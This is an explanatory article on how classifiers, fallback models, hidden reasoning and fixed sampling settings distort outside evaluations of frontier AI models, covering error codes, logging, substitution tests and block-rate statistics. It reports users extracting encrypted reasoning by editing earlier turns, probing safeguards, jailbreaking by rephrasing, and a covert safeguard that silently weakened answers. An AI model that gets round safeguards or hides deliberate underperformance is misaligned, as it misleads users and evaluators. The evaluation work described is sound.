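# How output classifiers, cut-off responses and hidden reasoning distort outside measurement of AI models

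## What stands between an outside tester and the model

Outside evaluation of an AI model is testing by people who do not work for the company that built it, such as academic groups, government institutes, specialist testing firms and customers deciding what to buy. These testers almost never have a copy of the most capable ("frontier") models. The weights, the billions of numbers that training produced, stay on the provider's computers, and testers use the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their programs send text over the internet and get text back. Providers built these interfaces to sell a service and added filters and limits to suit that purpose. Each filter or limit removes or distorts some evidence about what the model can do.

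The *underlying model* is the trained model without the filters and limits of the service around it, and the *safeguarded model* is what customers reach, with those filters and limits in place. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, made this difference unusually visible in June 2026, when it released one underlying model under two names. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 hands certain requests in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. The pairing continues in the 5.2 versions. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* lists the same capabilities for both, with Mythos available only to organisations that Anthropic has verified.

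### The path of a request

Suppose a tester running a cybersecurity test asks the model to find the flaw in a short program and write code that exploits it.

First, an *input classifier*, a system separate from the model, screens the request before or as the model starts to answer. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes classifiers as smaller AI systems that detect when someone asks for a safeguarded task or when the model produces harmful output. If the input classifier flags the request, it triggers a *block*, and the tester gets either a notice or an answer from a *fallback*, a second and usually less capable model that answers instead. A block keeps the tester from learning the most basic fact, whether the model could have done the task, because the model never made a full attempt. Harmless requests can be blocked too. Anthropic's developer guide *Refusals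 and fallback* warns that benign work in security, life science or machine learning can trigger the company's classifiers.

Anthropic calls these events refusals, which can cause confusion with a *model refusal*, where the model itself declines in ordinary text without a classifier. A service can have both. OpenAI, for example, combines refusals trained into the model with system-level classifiers and offline abuse detection. Model refusals also hide capability, and removing the classifiers does not prevent them. A tester who wants to avoid them needs a *helpful-only model*, a version trained to follow instructions without being trained to refuse.

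*Behold Mythos!*, a June 2026 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 degrades its responses to prompts about building cutting-edge AI. This is worse for a tester than a block, because the tester can mistake a weakened answer for the model's best.

If the request gets through, the model starts to write, usually working through the problem at length, trying and abandoning approaches, before it answers. Providers do not show this text in full, so it is called *hidden reasoning*. In the exploit example, a wrong final answer looks much the same whether the model found the flaw but made a mistake in the last line of code or never understood the program. The reasoning would show which happened. Providers withhold it by choice, not for technical reasons. Developers who run gpt-oss, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, can read its raw reasoning, while OpenAI's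 *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* rules out such access on the company's hosted models "for the time being".

Reasoning and answer both come out one *token* at a time, a token being a word or piece of a word. At each step the model computes a score *z* for every token in its vocabulary, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / Σ exp(z(j) / T)

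where the sum runs over all tokens *j*. It then draws the next token at random according to these probabilities. *T* is the temperature. Near zero, almost all the probability goes to the token with the highest score, and repeated runs come out much alike; a higher *T* gives unlikely tokens more of a chance. Two other controls, top_p and top_k, restrict the draw to the likeliest tokens. Together these are the *sampling settings*. Fixing them takes away the tester's means of making the model more repeatable or more varied, and with it one way of finding out whether a failure is typical or just an unlucky draw.

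A *log-probability* is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to a token. A token at 90% has a log-probability of about −0.11, and one at 40% about −0.92. Without these numbers, the tester sees which answer came out but cannot directly measure how strongly the model favoured it or how close the right answer came. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature, top_p and the log-probability options from any request with reasoning switched on. GPT-6 Astra has no setting that switches reasoning off, so its testers cannot use any of these options. Anthropic tells users of Fable 5.2 to leave out temperature, top_p and top_k. Anthropic also rejects prefilled answers, an older technique in which the tester writes the first words of the reply and the model continues from there.

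An *output classifier* may screen an answer while the model is generating it and stop it part way. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* describes cyber and biology classifiers that sometimes pause the text for several seconds to review it, and acknowledges that they occasionally interrupt legitimate work. An answer or agent run that ends before the model has finished is a *cut-off response*. A token limit can also cause one. Hidden reasoning counts against that limit, so a run can use up its whole allowance before it produces any visible text, as OpenAI's *Reasoning models* warns. A cut-off response is missing its end, which for most tasks is the part that a grader marks. If the model is cut off while writing an exploit, for example, the tester can't run the finished exploit to see whether it works.

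The last component is a summariser. Anthropic's *Thinking* explains that a different model writes the *reasoning summary*, a shortened account that some interfaces return in place of the hidden reasoning, and that no display setting returns the original. Anthropic maintains that the summary preserves the key ideas. This may well be true, but the tester cannot check it, and a summary can drop the details that matter most to an evaluator, such as a passing doubt or a remark that the task looks like a test. Anthropic's recent models omit even the summary unless the developer asks for it.

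The tester therefore receives all or part of a final text, another model's text, or a notice that the response was blocked, along with some token counts and perhaps a summary.

### Why providers set these limits

The classifiers are mainly there to prevent misuse. Anthropic's own assessments found that Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. In its account of the biology safeguards, the company argues that harmful requests are hard to tell from good ones. For example, to develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash, and a request for help with that work would look dangerous. Anthropic therefore launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, accepting that this would affect many harmless users. It says the alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months.

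In August 2026 Anthropic retrained the classifier, and biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in its tests. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model. Biology results from June and late August therefore come from different safeguarded models, even though both are called Fable 5.

OpenAI rates Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability in its safety framework, and has added automated checks to block harmful responses.

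The second reason is *distillation*, which means training a rival model on another model's outputs. Reasoning is especially valuable for this because it shows the rival model how to work through a problem as well as what to answer. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes campaigns that use thousands of fake accounts. Anthropic encrypts the reasoning that passes back and forth in a conversation, but users found they could get Claude to decrypt and print it by editing earlier turns. The interface now checks for such edits. Anthropic also argues that distillation is a safety risk because a model trained this way can inherit the original's capabilities without its safeguards against cyberattacks or weapons development.

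OpenAI gave a different mix of reasons when it first hid a model's reasoning. In *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), it said it wanted to be able to monitor the reasoning for signs of, for example, manipulation. It argued that this would work only if the model was free to write its reasoning unaltered, so OpenAI could not train the text to comply with its policies. It did not want to show users the unpolished result. It also cited user experience and competitive advantage, and acknowledged that the decision had disadvantages.

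These reasons are not equally strong. The misuse argument is serious for models at this level, and it would be odd to ask a provider to drop its biology filters for everyone so that evaluators could get cleaner data. The case for hiding reasoning is more mixed. Companies have both commercial and safety reasons to hide it, and an outsider cannot tell how much each influenced the decision. The monitoring argument is a reason to keep raw reasoning from the general public, but not from a vetted evaluator who has agreed not to train on it.

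### How access narrowed

Earlier commercial interfaces returned much more information. OpenAI's log-probability option, for example, can return up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position, each with its log-probability, according to the code of AI SDK, a third-party kit for developers. The first big reduction came in September 2024 with OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, which showed users only a summary of that reasoning. Misuse classifiers came next. Anthropic added them to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 for requests related to weapons, and OpenAI strengthened its cyber safeguards with each launch after February 2026. Meanwhile, users lost their remaining control over sampling. Claude Opus 4.6 had accepted any sampling values, but Opus 4.7 accepted only the defaults, according to AllThings.How's list of changes. Opus 4.7 also stopped returning reasoning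 summaries unless asked. Fable 5 introduced the broad classifiers with automatic fallback in June 2026. Anthropic presented them as an extension of classifiers it had been running for some time.

### Two questions that one number cannot answer

A test of a frontier model may measure what the underlying model can do or what a customer of the safeguarded model receives. A government estimating what would happen if someone stole the weights needs the first measurement, as does anyone worried about what the developer's own staff or specially approved customers could do with the model. A hospital choosing a product needs the second.

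Suppose a model could solve 80 of 100 cybersecurity tasks without its classifiers. The classifiers block 70 of the tasks, including 56 that the model would have solved, and the model solves 24 of the remaining 30. If the tester counts every blocked task as a failure, the score is 24%. That score accurately describes what an ordinary customer would get from the model on these tasks, but it underestimates what the model can do by 56 percentage points. A tester with unfiltered access would report 80%, which would badly mislead a security team that planned to buy the public version.

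In 2026, OpenAI was involved in an incident with Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI had switched off its production safeguards at the time as part of its testing procedure, and that it believes, based on retrospective tests, that those safeguards would have prevented the incident. If OpenAI is right, testers who examined the model with its safeguards on would have had no warning of the incident, though they would have described the commercial service correctly.

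The answer to the second question, what a customer receives, depends on how hard the customer tries. A tester who sends each item once, in plain words, measures what an honest user receives. Someone with a motive will rephrase the request, split it up or try to *jailbreak* the system (trick it into answering despite its safeguards). The 24% in the example does not measure what that person would receive.

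### Why a failure behind filters proves little

If the model writes an exploit that runs, it can write that exploit, regardless of any filters between the tester and the model. As in any test, the answer might have been in the training data, and a single correct choice among four options could be a guess. The interface does not add to these doubts, provided that the tested model is the one that answered.

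A failure is much weaker evidence because it has many possible causes. The classifier may have blocked the request, the token limit may have cut off the run, the prompt may have been poor, or a different temperature might have helped. The model may also be unable to do the task. The failure shows the limits of the underlying model only in this last case, which can be hard for an outside tester to distinguish from the others.

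For blocks the argument can be made exact. For each task *i*, let c(i) be 1 if the underlying model would solve it with the tester's prompts and settings, and 0 otherwise. Let b(i) be 1 if the safeguards block the task. With *N* tasks, the *blocks-as-failures score*, the share correct among all items with every block counted as wrong, is

S = (1/N) Σ c(i) × (1 − b(i)) = (1/N) Σ c(i) − (1/N) Σ c(i) × b(i)

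The first term on the right is the underlying model's true score on the test. The second is the share of tasks that were both solvable and blocked. This share cannot be negative, so *S* cannot exceed the true score, apart from chance variation between runs. A tester doesn't know the size of the gap, because they see which tasks were blocked but not c(i) for those tasks.

Even the true score in this formula may understate the model's capability, because it assumes the tester's own prompts and settings. Hidden reasoning and fixed settings hinder *elicitation*, the effort to draw out a model's best performance, and a later user may find a better prompt. Scores obtained from outside therefore tend to be lower bounds on capability. To argue for an upper bound, a tester needs some advantage over later users, such as access to a helpful-only model or permission to train the model further on the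 task.

Leaving out the blocked items can make the score too high, so the result is not a safe lower bound. In the invented example, the *answered-only score*, the share correct among items the tested model answered itself, is 24 out of 30, or 80%. It matches the true score only because the classifiers in the example block easy and hard tasks in equal proportion. If they had blocked mostly hard tasks, the answered-only score would have been too high.

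Fallbacks create the other exception. Suppose that the 70 blocked tasks go to a second model, which solves 35 of them. The *blended score*, the share of all tasks solved when fallback answers are counted for the tested model, is then 24 plus 35, or 59%. That is the right figure for a customer who has the fallback switched on, but it is far too high for the safeguarded model alone, which solved only 24 tasks. The blended score will usually still be lower than the underlying model's own score would be, because providers choose weaker models as fallbacks, but not always, since a fallback may solve tasks that the stronger model would have got wrong.

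## Recording what came back and which model answered

Most of the causes of failure described above leave some trace in the provider's reply, but a simple test script discards it. The script compares only the reply's text with the answer key, so it counts a reply with no text as a wrong answer.

### Five events that a simple script scores alike

On the exploit test, five quite different events produce the same zero:

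- a wrong answer, where the model writes an exploit that does not work
- a model refusal, where the model writes a paragraph declining the task
- a block, where a classifier stops the request or the answer
- a validation error, where the interface rejects the request itself, for example because the script set a temperature that the model does not accept
- a network or rate-limit failure, where the connection drops or the tester has sent too many requests in a short time

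Only the wrong answer is evidence about the model's skill. To separate the five cases, the script should check the parts of the reply in a fixed order, with the text last.

The record starts with the HTTP status code, the three-digit number that a web server sends with every reply. A code of 200 means the server handled the request, a code in the 400s means something was wrong with the request, and a code in the 500s means the server failed. Rate limits have their own code, 429. Rate limits and server failures are usually unrelated to the task's content, so the script can wait and resend the request. Most other codes in the 400s mean the script needs fixing, but the tester should still read the error message because some of these errors concern content. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, for instance, lists copyright checks under code 400 along with ordinary validation.

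If the request went through, the script reads the provider's code for why the text stopped, and then the name of the model that answered. The text should be graded only after these checks. Anthropic returns a model refusal as ordinary text with no special code, so someone has to find refusals by reading the answers, or by having another model label them and checking a sample by hand.

### What each provider returns

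Anthropic reports a block with status 200, which means success, and puts `refusal` in the `stop_reason` field, so a program that checks only for errors will miss it. Testers can also submit many requests together as a batch and collect the results later. Anthropic says a blocked item in a batch is marked `succeeded`, so a batch can be full of blocks and still report no errors.

A second field gives the category of the block: `cyber`, `bio`, `frontier_llm` (help with developing competing AI models), `reasoning_extraction` (attempts to make the model reproduce its hidden reasoning) or `general_harms` (other policy areas). Some blocks have no category, and Anthropic describes this as normal and permanent. A script should therefore detect blocks by the stop reason and treat the category as extra information.

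Ordinary test prompts can trigger a `reasoning_extraction` block. Many ask the model to write its working in a scratchpad before answering, or to fill in a "reasoning" field in a structured reply, and Anthropic lists both as common causes. If this wording is in a system prompt or tool description that every task shares, it can cause blocks even in tasks unrelated to security or biology. Anthropic recommends no fallback for this category, so the tester has to change the prompt, for example to ask for a short explanation.

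A block can arrive before any output or in the middle of the answer. Anthropic advises developers to discard any text that came before the block; the section on cut-off responses discusses that text's value to an evaluator. Anthropic also warns that the conversation will keep producing refusals unless the developer removes or rewords the turn that triggered the block. One block at step 12 of an agent run can therefore become a dozen, so a tester should count affected tasks separately from blocked requests.

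Some empty or unfinished replies have causes other than a classifier. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* describes replies of two or three tokens that have no content but carry the code for a normal finish. They typically follow a tool result, often because the developer's program added text after the result, which led the model to end its turn. The code `pause_turn` means that a loop of tool calls on Anthropic's servers has reached its limit, which is ten rounds by default. A script that treats this pause as the end will grade an unfinished answer.

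OpenAI reports a cybersecurity block as an error with the code `cyber_policy`. A script that logs every error as a network failure will hide it. The meaning of the error depends on the tester's account. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, it normally means that suspicious activity in the organisation's traffic has passed a threshold and that OpenAI has temporarily withdrawn access to the model. The task that received the error may then be harmless, because the error reflects what the account sent earlier. Organisations with zero data retention, whose traffic OpenAI does not store, can also receive the error for a single request, sometimes in the middle of a streamed answer.

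A cybersecurity test sends many suspicious requests close together, so testers should plan for a suspension. OpenAI asks customers to attach a `safety_identifier`, a stable code for each end user. Without one, OpenAI may suspend the whole organisation, and its appeals process refers to a period of seven days. If a tester runs tasks by subject, with cryptography last, and loses access halfway through, every cryptography task fails and the model appears to be bad at cryptography. Running the tasks in random order prevents this pattern, and the time of the first `cyber_policy` error shows where the affected results begin.

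Biology requests produce a separate set of signals. If a request fails a check before the streamed answer begins, OpenAI stops it and no text appears. For a serious violation, OpenAI blocks the identifier, and all later GPT-5 requests under it return an `identifier blocked` error. OpenAI says it cannot currently undo the block. According to OpenAI's help pages, many risky requests to the GPT-5.6 models Sol and Terra can lead to extra checks on every request from the account, including requests on unrelated subjects. These checks mainly add delay, which a test with a strict time limit could record as failure.

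OpenAI's response object has two more useful fields. One gives the reason for an incomplete answer, such as `max_output_tokens` or `content_filter`. OpenAI specifies that the other gives the cyber access programme in effect for that response: `standard`, `daybreak_blue` or `daybreak_red`. The Daybreak programmes are for security professionals whom OpenAI has approved. Two testers can therefore send the same task to the same model name and get different behaviour. The name may not even identify which model answered, because for approved projects the model behind an *alias*, a general name that points to a particular version, can change and depends on the account's access. In agent tests, the error details may also include a review label for an action such as a potentially unintended data transfer, according to OpenAI's reference.

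Google's responses show whether a filter blocked the prompt or the answer. If the prompt was blocked, the response has a `promptFeedback` field and no candidate answers. If the answer was blocked, there is a candidate with a `finishReason` but no content. Google's *Safety and content filters* lists the current finish reasons. `STOP` is a natural end and `MAX_TOKENS` a token limit. `SAFETY` comes from filters that the customer can adjust, which are off by default for Gemini 2.5 Flash and later models. `PROHIBITED_CONTENT` and `SPII` (sensitive personal information) come from filters that the customer cannot adjust. `RECITATION` marks text that may repeat a source too closely, and `OTHER` covers everything else. Google notes under `OTHER` that Gemini does not support all languages, which could matter in a multilingual test. Agents can also return `UNEXPECTED_TOOL_CALL`, which comes from a fault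 in the model's output or the tester's set-up rather than a filter, and marks a tool call that makes no sense, such as a call to a tool that the tester never declared.

Google also keeps its adjustable filters fixed for each released model version. That makes comparisons over time easier than with Fable 5, whose biology classifier changed in August under the same model name.

The codes do not cover everything. On Google's developer forum, Daniel, a user working with legal documents, reported that `RECITATION` blocks returned an empty object without the usual "role" field, which broke programs that expected one. A tester's software might log such a block as a crash. Another forum post, *Gemini 3.0/2.5 API returns HTTP 200 with empty content*, describes replies with status 200, finish reason `STOP`, about 1,500 reasoning tokens and no answer. A normal finish has the same codes, but the token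 counts distinguish the two, which is a good reason to save them. These are individual users' reports, so they show that such replies occur but not how often.

| Event | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block before any text | Status 200, stop reason `refusal`, no content | `cyber_policy` error, or a biology stream that never starts | `promptFeedback` with a reason, no candidate |
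| Block after the answer has begun | Stop reason `refusal` after partial text | `cyber_policy` error during the stream, or incomplete reason `content_filter` | Finish reason such as `SAFETY`, content removed |
| Token limit | `max_tokens` or `model_context_window_exceeded` | Incomplete reason `max_output_tokens` | `MAX_TOKENS` |
| Account restriction | | `cyber_policy` or `identifier blocked` on later requests | |

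Testers who reach a model through a cloud reseller or a library that converts between formats should also save the original reply. If a converter changes Google's `SAFETY` to a plain "stop", the converted reply no longer shows that a safety filter stopped it.

### When another model answers

A complete answer may still come from a model the tester did not request. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as highly capable in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* says that automated monitors sent high-risk traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2. The API request logs showed which model had responded. In Codex, OpenAI's coding product, only the latest test version of the command-line program displayed a notice at first, though OpenAI promised to add notices to its other programs within days. The checks mostly applied to whole accounts, and affected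 users could regain GPT-5.3-Codex by joining an identity-checking programme. A tester who looked only at the answers could easily have published GPT-5.2's results as those of GPT-5.3-Codex.

What happens after a block depends on where the tester uses Fable 5. In Anthropic's own apps, the request goes automatically to an Opus model and the user sees a notice. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, the ordinary API blocks the request unless the developer has asked for a fallback, while some other Claude interfaces always fall back and the developer cannot turn this off. People who test "Fable 5" through different interfaces could therefore be measuring different systems.

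A developer who wants fallbacks can name up to three models or let Anthropic choose one for each category of block. The reply then normally names the answering model in its `model` field, marks where one model hands over to the next, and lists every attempt under `usage.iterations`. If the fallback model is busy, Anthropic returns the block instead, so the share of fallback answers can vary with traffic.

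How the fallback model takes over depends on whether the answer is streamed. When a block interrupts a streamed answer, the fallback model continues from the visible text without the first model's reasoning, so the finished answer is the work of two models. When the tester has asked for the whole answer at once, Anthropic drops the partial text and the fallback model starts again from the beginning. Running the same task in the two modes may therefore give answers of different quality. When the answer comes all at once, the `model` field shows the fallback model. A stream sends that field at the start, before the block, so it shows the model the tester requested. The tester then has to identify the answering model from the handover marker or from the list of attempts at the end of the stream.

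*Sticky routing* also affects longer conversations. Once a conversation has fallen back, later turns that allow fallbacks go to the fallback model without trying the requested one first. Anthropic does this to avoid paying for attempts that its classifiers would probably block again. The routing decision lasts about an hour. Because no model declined these later turns, they contain no handover marker. The tester can recognise them from the `model` field, and from a list of attempts that has an entry for the fallback model but none for the requested one.

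Suppose an agent takes 60 steps to attack a practice network and a classifier blocks step 5. Opus 4.8 may then take all of steps 5 to 60. A script that searches the text for handover markers would find only one and count 1 fallback step instead of 56. Anthropic calls the routing best-effort, so Fable 5 may also return later in the run. The log therefore needs to record which model answered each turn. Anthropic recognises a conversation by a *hash*, a short code computed from its opening text, and shares the routing decision across the organisation. A new run with an identical opening could match a stored code, so a tester who repeats tasks within the hour should check the answering model from the first turn. Testers who want only Fable 5's own work can avoid the problem by leaving fallbacks off. The section on missing answers discusses how to score a second model's answers.

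### Fable 5's invisible limit

All of these substitutions leave a record, but Anthropic first designed one of Fable 5's safeguards to leave none. That safeguard produced the weakened answers on AI development mentioned earlier. It covered work on frontier language models, such as building the systems that train them or designing AI chips. The original system card, published with the model on June 9, 2026, said that Fable 5 would still answer such requests itself, but less effectively and without telling the user.

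Anthropic has since replaced the passage, but the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quoted the original in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. It named three methods. Prompt modification changes the instructions the model receives. Steering vectors are numbers added to the model's internal activity to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of additional weights, which the provider can switch on when needed. Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

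Researchers objected within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, calling the hidden limit "appalling". Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai argued that Anthropic was keeping its best model for its own frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. On June 10 Anthropic apologised and said it would make the safeguard visible. It told Fortune (2026) that flagged requests would fall back to Opus 4.8 and that API users would receive a reason. The next day it revised the system card.

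*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a statement to developers in which Anthropic gave a technical reason for the original design. The company explained that people can probe a visible safeguard to find out what triggers it, so it has to be broader to be robust and catches more harmless requests, while an invisible one can be narrow. Mowshowitz accepted this logic but thought the choice was a serious mistake, because everyone who got a strange answer about machine learning would now suspect sabotage, including the great majority whom the limit never affected. Willison wanted Anthropic to drop restrictions on this subject altogether.

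For an evaluator, the invisible design is much worse than a broad visible one. The 0.03% figure is for all traffic, and the share would be much higher in a test of AI research ability, which consists largely of the tasks that the limit targets. In an invented test of 100 tasks on training large models, the underlying model can solve 60. The safeguard affects 80 tasks, including 48 that the model would have solved. If the safeguard is visible and there is no fallback, the tester sees 80 blocks and 12 solved tasks. The score is 12%, and the tester can see that most of the test is missing. If the safeguard is invisible and the weakened model still solves 16 of the 80, the score is 28% and the test looks complete. If an older model had scored 40%, the tester would report that the new model was worse at AI research, when it was much better.

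With visible blocks, the tester also knows that the missing tasks could have added at most 80 points. With an invisible limit, the tester has no such maximum, because they cannot tell which failures the limit may have caused. Repeating the test would not help, since the limit would weaken the repeat runs too. Governments and safety groups test AI research ability because they want early warning that AI might speed up its own development, so underestimating that ability would be dangerous.

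The reversal took about two days, but results on AI development tasks from Fable 5's first days should still carry the exact date. Outsiders knew about the limit only because Anthropic had disclosed it in a 319-page document. Mowshowitz points out that all AI companies inhibit some outputs in ways that users cannot see, often through training. No logging procedure will reveal these limits, so testers should read the system card for the exact model version before they interpret a low score.

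### Settings in the Inspect tool

Many evaluators use an existing testing tool instead of writing their own scripts. One such tool is Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. Inspect runs the tasks, calls the model, grades the results and keeps logs. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* explains that, by default, Inspect records an Anthropic block under the stop reason `content_filter` but otherwise treats it like any other output. Unless the tester has allowed retries, the agent stops and the task goes on to grading, where it typically scores zero and is "indistinguishable from a genuine failure". The stop reason is still in the log, but the headline score does not reflect it.

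With the setting `fail_on_refusal` switched on, a block instead produces an error that names the model, its role in the test and the category of the block. Inspect stops at any task error by default, so this setting alone ends the entire evaluation at the first block. To mark the blocked tasks and continue, the tester also uses `--no-fail-on-error`. The blocked tasks then form a separate group in the results, which the tester can count and score by whatever rule the report adopts.

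The model that grades the answers can trigger a classifier too. A Claude model judging whether an exploit works has to read the exploit, and a block can cause a good answer to be graded wrongly. An evaluation-wide `fail_on_refusal` also covers graders, unless the tester gives the grader a different setting. Agent software can suppress the warning if it runs inside the same process and catches all errors from its model calls.

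The retry setting, `retry_refusals`, can affect results. Inspect's basic agent does not retry after a block by default, while its built-in `deepagent` retries three times, so testers using different agents give the model different numbers of chances. Anthropic notes that resending a blocked request to the same model usually brings another refusal, but some may get through. A report should therefore state the number of attempts.

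With `fallback_models`, Inspect uses Anthropic's fallback and records which model gave each answer, the number of fallbacks in each task, and the turns that sticky routing sent straight to the second model. The setting works only on Anthropic's own API. Inspect ignores it, with a warning, in batches and on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms, so moving an evaluation to one of these platforms may change the score from one that blends both models' answers to one that counts blocks as failures. According to UK AISI's documentation, the API does not report the category of a block when a fallback answers, but Anthropic describes a handover marker that includes it. A tester who needs the category can save the raw reply and check for it there.

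A test of the model's own ability is most informative with fallbacks off, `fail_on_refusal` on, and the evaluation set to continue after errors. A tester who also wants to know what customers receive should make a second run with the fallback customers would have.

### Statistical tests of which model answered

So far the tester has had to trust the model name in the reply. A reseller has a motive to falsify that name, since it can charge for an expensive model and serve a cheap one. Benchmark scores are a poor check of which model answered. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) shows that a slightly low score may come from a substitute model or from an undisclosed higher temperature.

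Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, proposed comparing the distribution of answers instead. The tester sends the same prompts many times to the suspect interface and to a trusted reference, and measures how similar the answers are within each sample and across the two:

D = (average similarity within sample 1) + (average similarity within sample 2) − 2 × (average similarity between the samples)

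Similarity here is the number of positions at which two answers have the same token or character. If the same model produced both samples, D should be close to zero. To judge whether an observed D is too large to be due to chance, the tester can shuffle the answers between the samples many times, recompute D each time, and count how often it is at least as large as the observed value.

With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test had a median power (the probability of detecting a difference that exists) of 77.4% against altered versions of a model, such as watermarked ones or ones compressed to run more cheaply (*quantised*). It caught every complete swap of one model for another except some within the Llama family, where power fell to about 75%. When Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, 11 differed from the weights Meta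 had released. A difference does not prove fraud, since compression or a faulty setting can also cause one.

Later methods need fewer or cheaper requests. In *KBF*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) ask about obscure facts at the edge of a model's knowledge, where a model often repeats the same wrong answer and other models give different ones. Their test caught all 155 substitutions they tried, raised no false alarm in 16 controls, and flagged 7 of 28 real reseller endpoints. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask models to pick from a short list of letters, numbers or colours, because models differ in which options they pick most often. An audit takes 250 requests and costs less than five US cents for the models they priced. For agents, *AgentProv* (2026) compares which tools a model chooses, and it rejected the false identity in all 630 pairs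 of models tested.

Partial substitution is harder to detect. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, looks for individual answers that the claimed model would have been very unlikely to write. When a substitute answered 10% of 200 requests, the test's power, or chance of detecting the substitution, was at least 69% in 13 of 16 settings. In the other three, where the substitute was an older release of the same model, power was 42%, 33% and zero. In a matched comparison that allowed for legitimate differences in configuration, neither Gao and colleagues' test nor the one in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) had any power against 10% substitution. The rank-based test and *API-TAIL* both need a local copy of the real model, so they can't be used on Claude, GPT or Gemini.

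For closed models, the only trusted reference is usually the provider's own interface. The tests can show whether a reseller matches the provider, or whether the provider's service has changed since the tester last sampled it. They cannot show that the provider's service was running the named model when the reference was sampled.

Filters create a further problem, because they choose the substitute according to the content of the request. Miao and colleagues write the answers from a mixed service as

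P(answer | x) = [1 − π(x)] × P₀(answer | x) + π(x) × P₁(answer | x)

where *x* is the request, P₀ describes the advertised model, P₁ the substitute, and π(x) is the chance that the request goes to the substitute. For a request to pick a colour, π(x) is practically zero. For a request to write an exploit, it may be close to one. The identity test would then pass, correctly, while the fallback answered most of the cybersecurity tasks. Fang and colleagues also warn that their estimates of the substituted share may not hold for overall traffic if routing depends on content.

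Random sampling of ordinary requests would probably not have found Fable 5's invisible limit either. The limit affected 0.03% of traffic, so a sample of 200 typical requests has only about a 6% chance of including an affected one. A tester who suspects that Opus 4.8 is answering in place of Fable 5 can do better by sending the same test tasks to Opus 4.8 directly and comparing the two sets of answers. A clear difference is evidence against a simple swap, though a changed prompt or added tools could also cause one. Similar answers are weaker evidence of a swap, particularly with few samples, because related models can write similar answers anyway.

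### What to log

The tester should save the complete raw reply for every request, including failed ones, and extract at least these fields:

- the task, run and turn number, the time with its time zone, and the provider's request identifier, which OpenAI's support staff ask for when a customer disputes a block
- the model requested, with its exact version where the provider offers one, and the platform used
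- whether the answer came as a stream, all at once or in a batch
- the full prompt, including system prompt and tool descriptions, with the token limit and all other settings
- the HTTP status and the exact error code and message
- the original stop, finish or incomplete reason, before any software translates it
- the category of any block, with "none" recorded as a value of its own
- whether the block came before or during the answer, with any partial text stored separately
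- the model that answered each turn, and every attempt listed in the reply
- the fallback settings, and the first turn that a different model answered
- the number of input, reasoning and visible output tokens
- the number of retries and the reason for each
- any block or error that affected the grading model
- the account, the safety identifier and the access programme in effect, along with warnings, suspensions and safety alerts, which OpenAI lets customers look up by number
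- the final label: correct, wrong, model refusal, block, validation error, network or rate-limit failure, or token limit, together with who or what assigned it

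## Measuring how much is blocked, and in which subjects

With such a log, a tester can calculate a *block rate*, the number of blocks divided by the number of attempts. The rate depends on whether an attempt means one request, one task or a whole session. If each step of an agent's work has a 1% chance of triggering a block, independently of the other steps, a 60-step task has a 45% chance of at least one block.

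When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic said that the safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. A tester might conclude that blocks will hardly affect the results. Yet this was the version that blocked almost all biology queries. Both statements can be true, because the overall rate *B* is an average weighted by traffic:

B = Σ w(s) × b(s)

w(s) is the share of sessions in subject *s*, and b(s) is the block rate in that subject. Suppose biology makes up 3% of sessions and all of them are blocked, while only 1% of other sessions are. The overall rate is then about 4%, but every item on a biology test is blocked. A block rate is therefore useful to an evaluator only if broken down by subject.

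### A worked example: 43 of 120

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* gives the clearest breakdown for Fable 5. This unsigned study was online by June 2026, before Anthropic retuned the biology classifier. It took the first 15 questions in each of eight subjects from MMLU, a standard set of multiple-choice exam questions. Each question went to Fable 5 once, through Anthropic's coding program Claude Code, with an instruction to reply with only the letter. Fable 5's safeguards blocked 43 of the 120 questions (36%). Opus 4.8 answered all 120 in the same set-up, so the blocks were not caused by a fault in the questions or the script.

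How far could 36% be from the rate in a larger set of similar questions? The Wilson interval is a good way to estimate this. For *k* blocks in *n* attempts, its two ends are

[2k + z² ± z√(z² + 4k(1 − k/n))] / [2(n + z²)]

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 43 of 120, 2k + z² is 89.84, the term after the ± is 20.95 and the denominator is 247.68. The interval therefore runs from 68.89 / 247.68 to 110.79 / 247.68, or from 27.8% to 44.7%. The simpler textbook interval, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), fails when a filter blocks everything or nothing. It would give high-school biology a rate of exactly 100%, with no uncertainty, on the strength of 15 questions.

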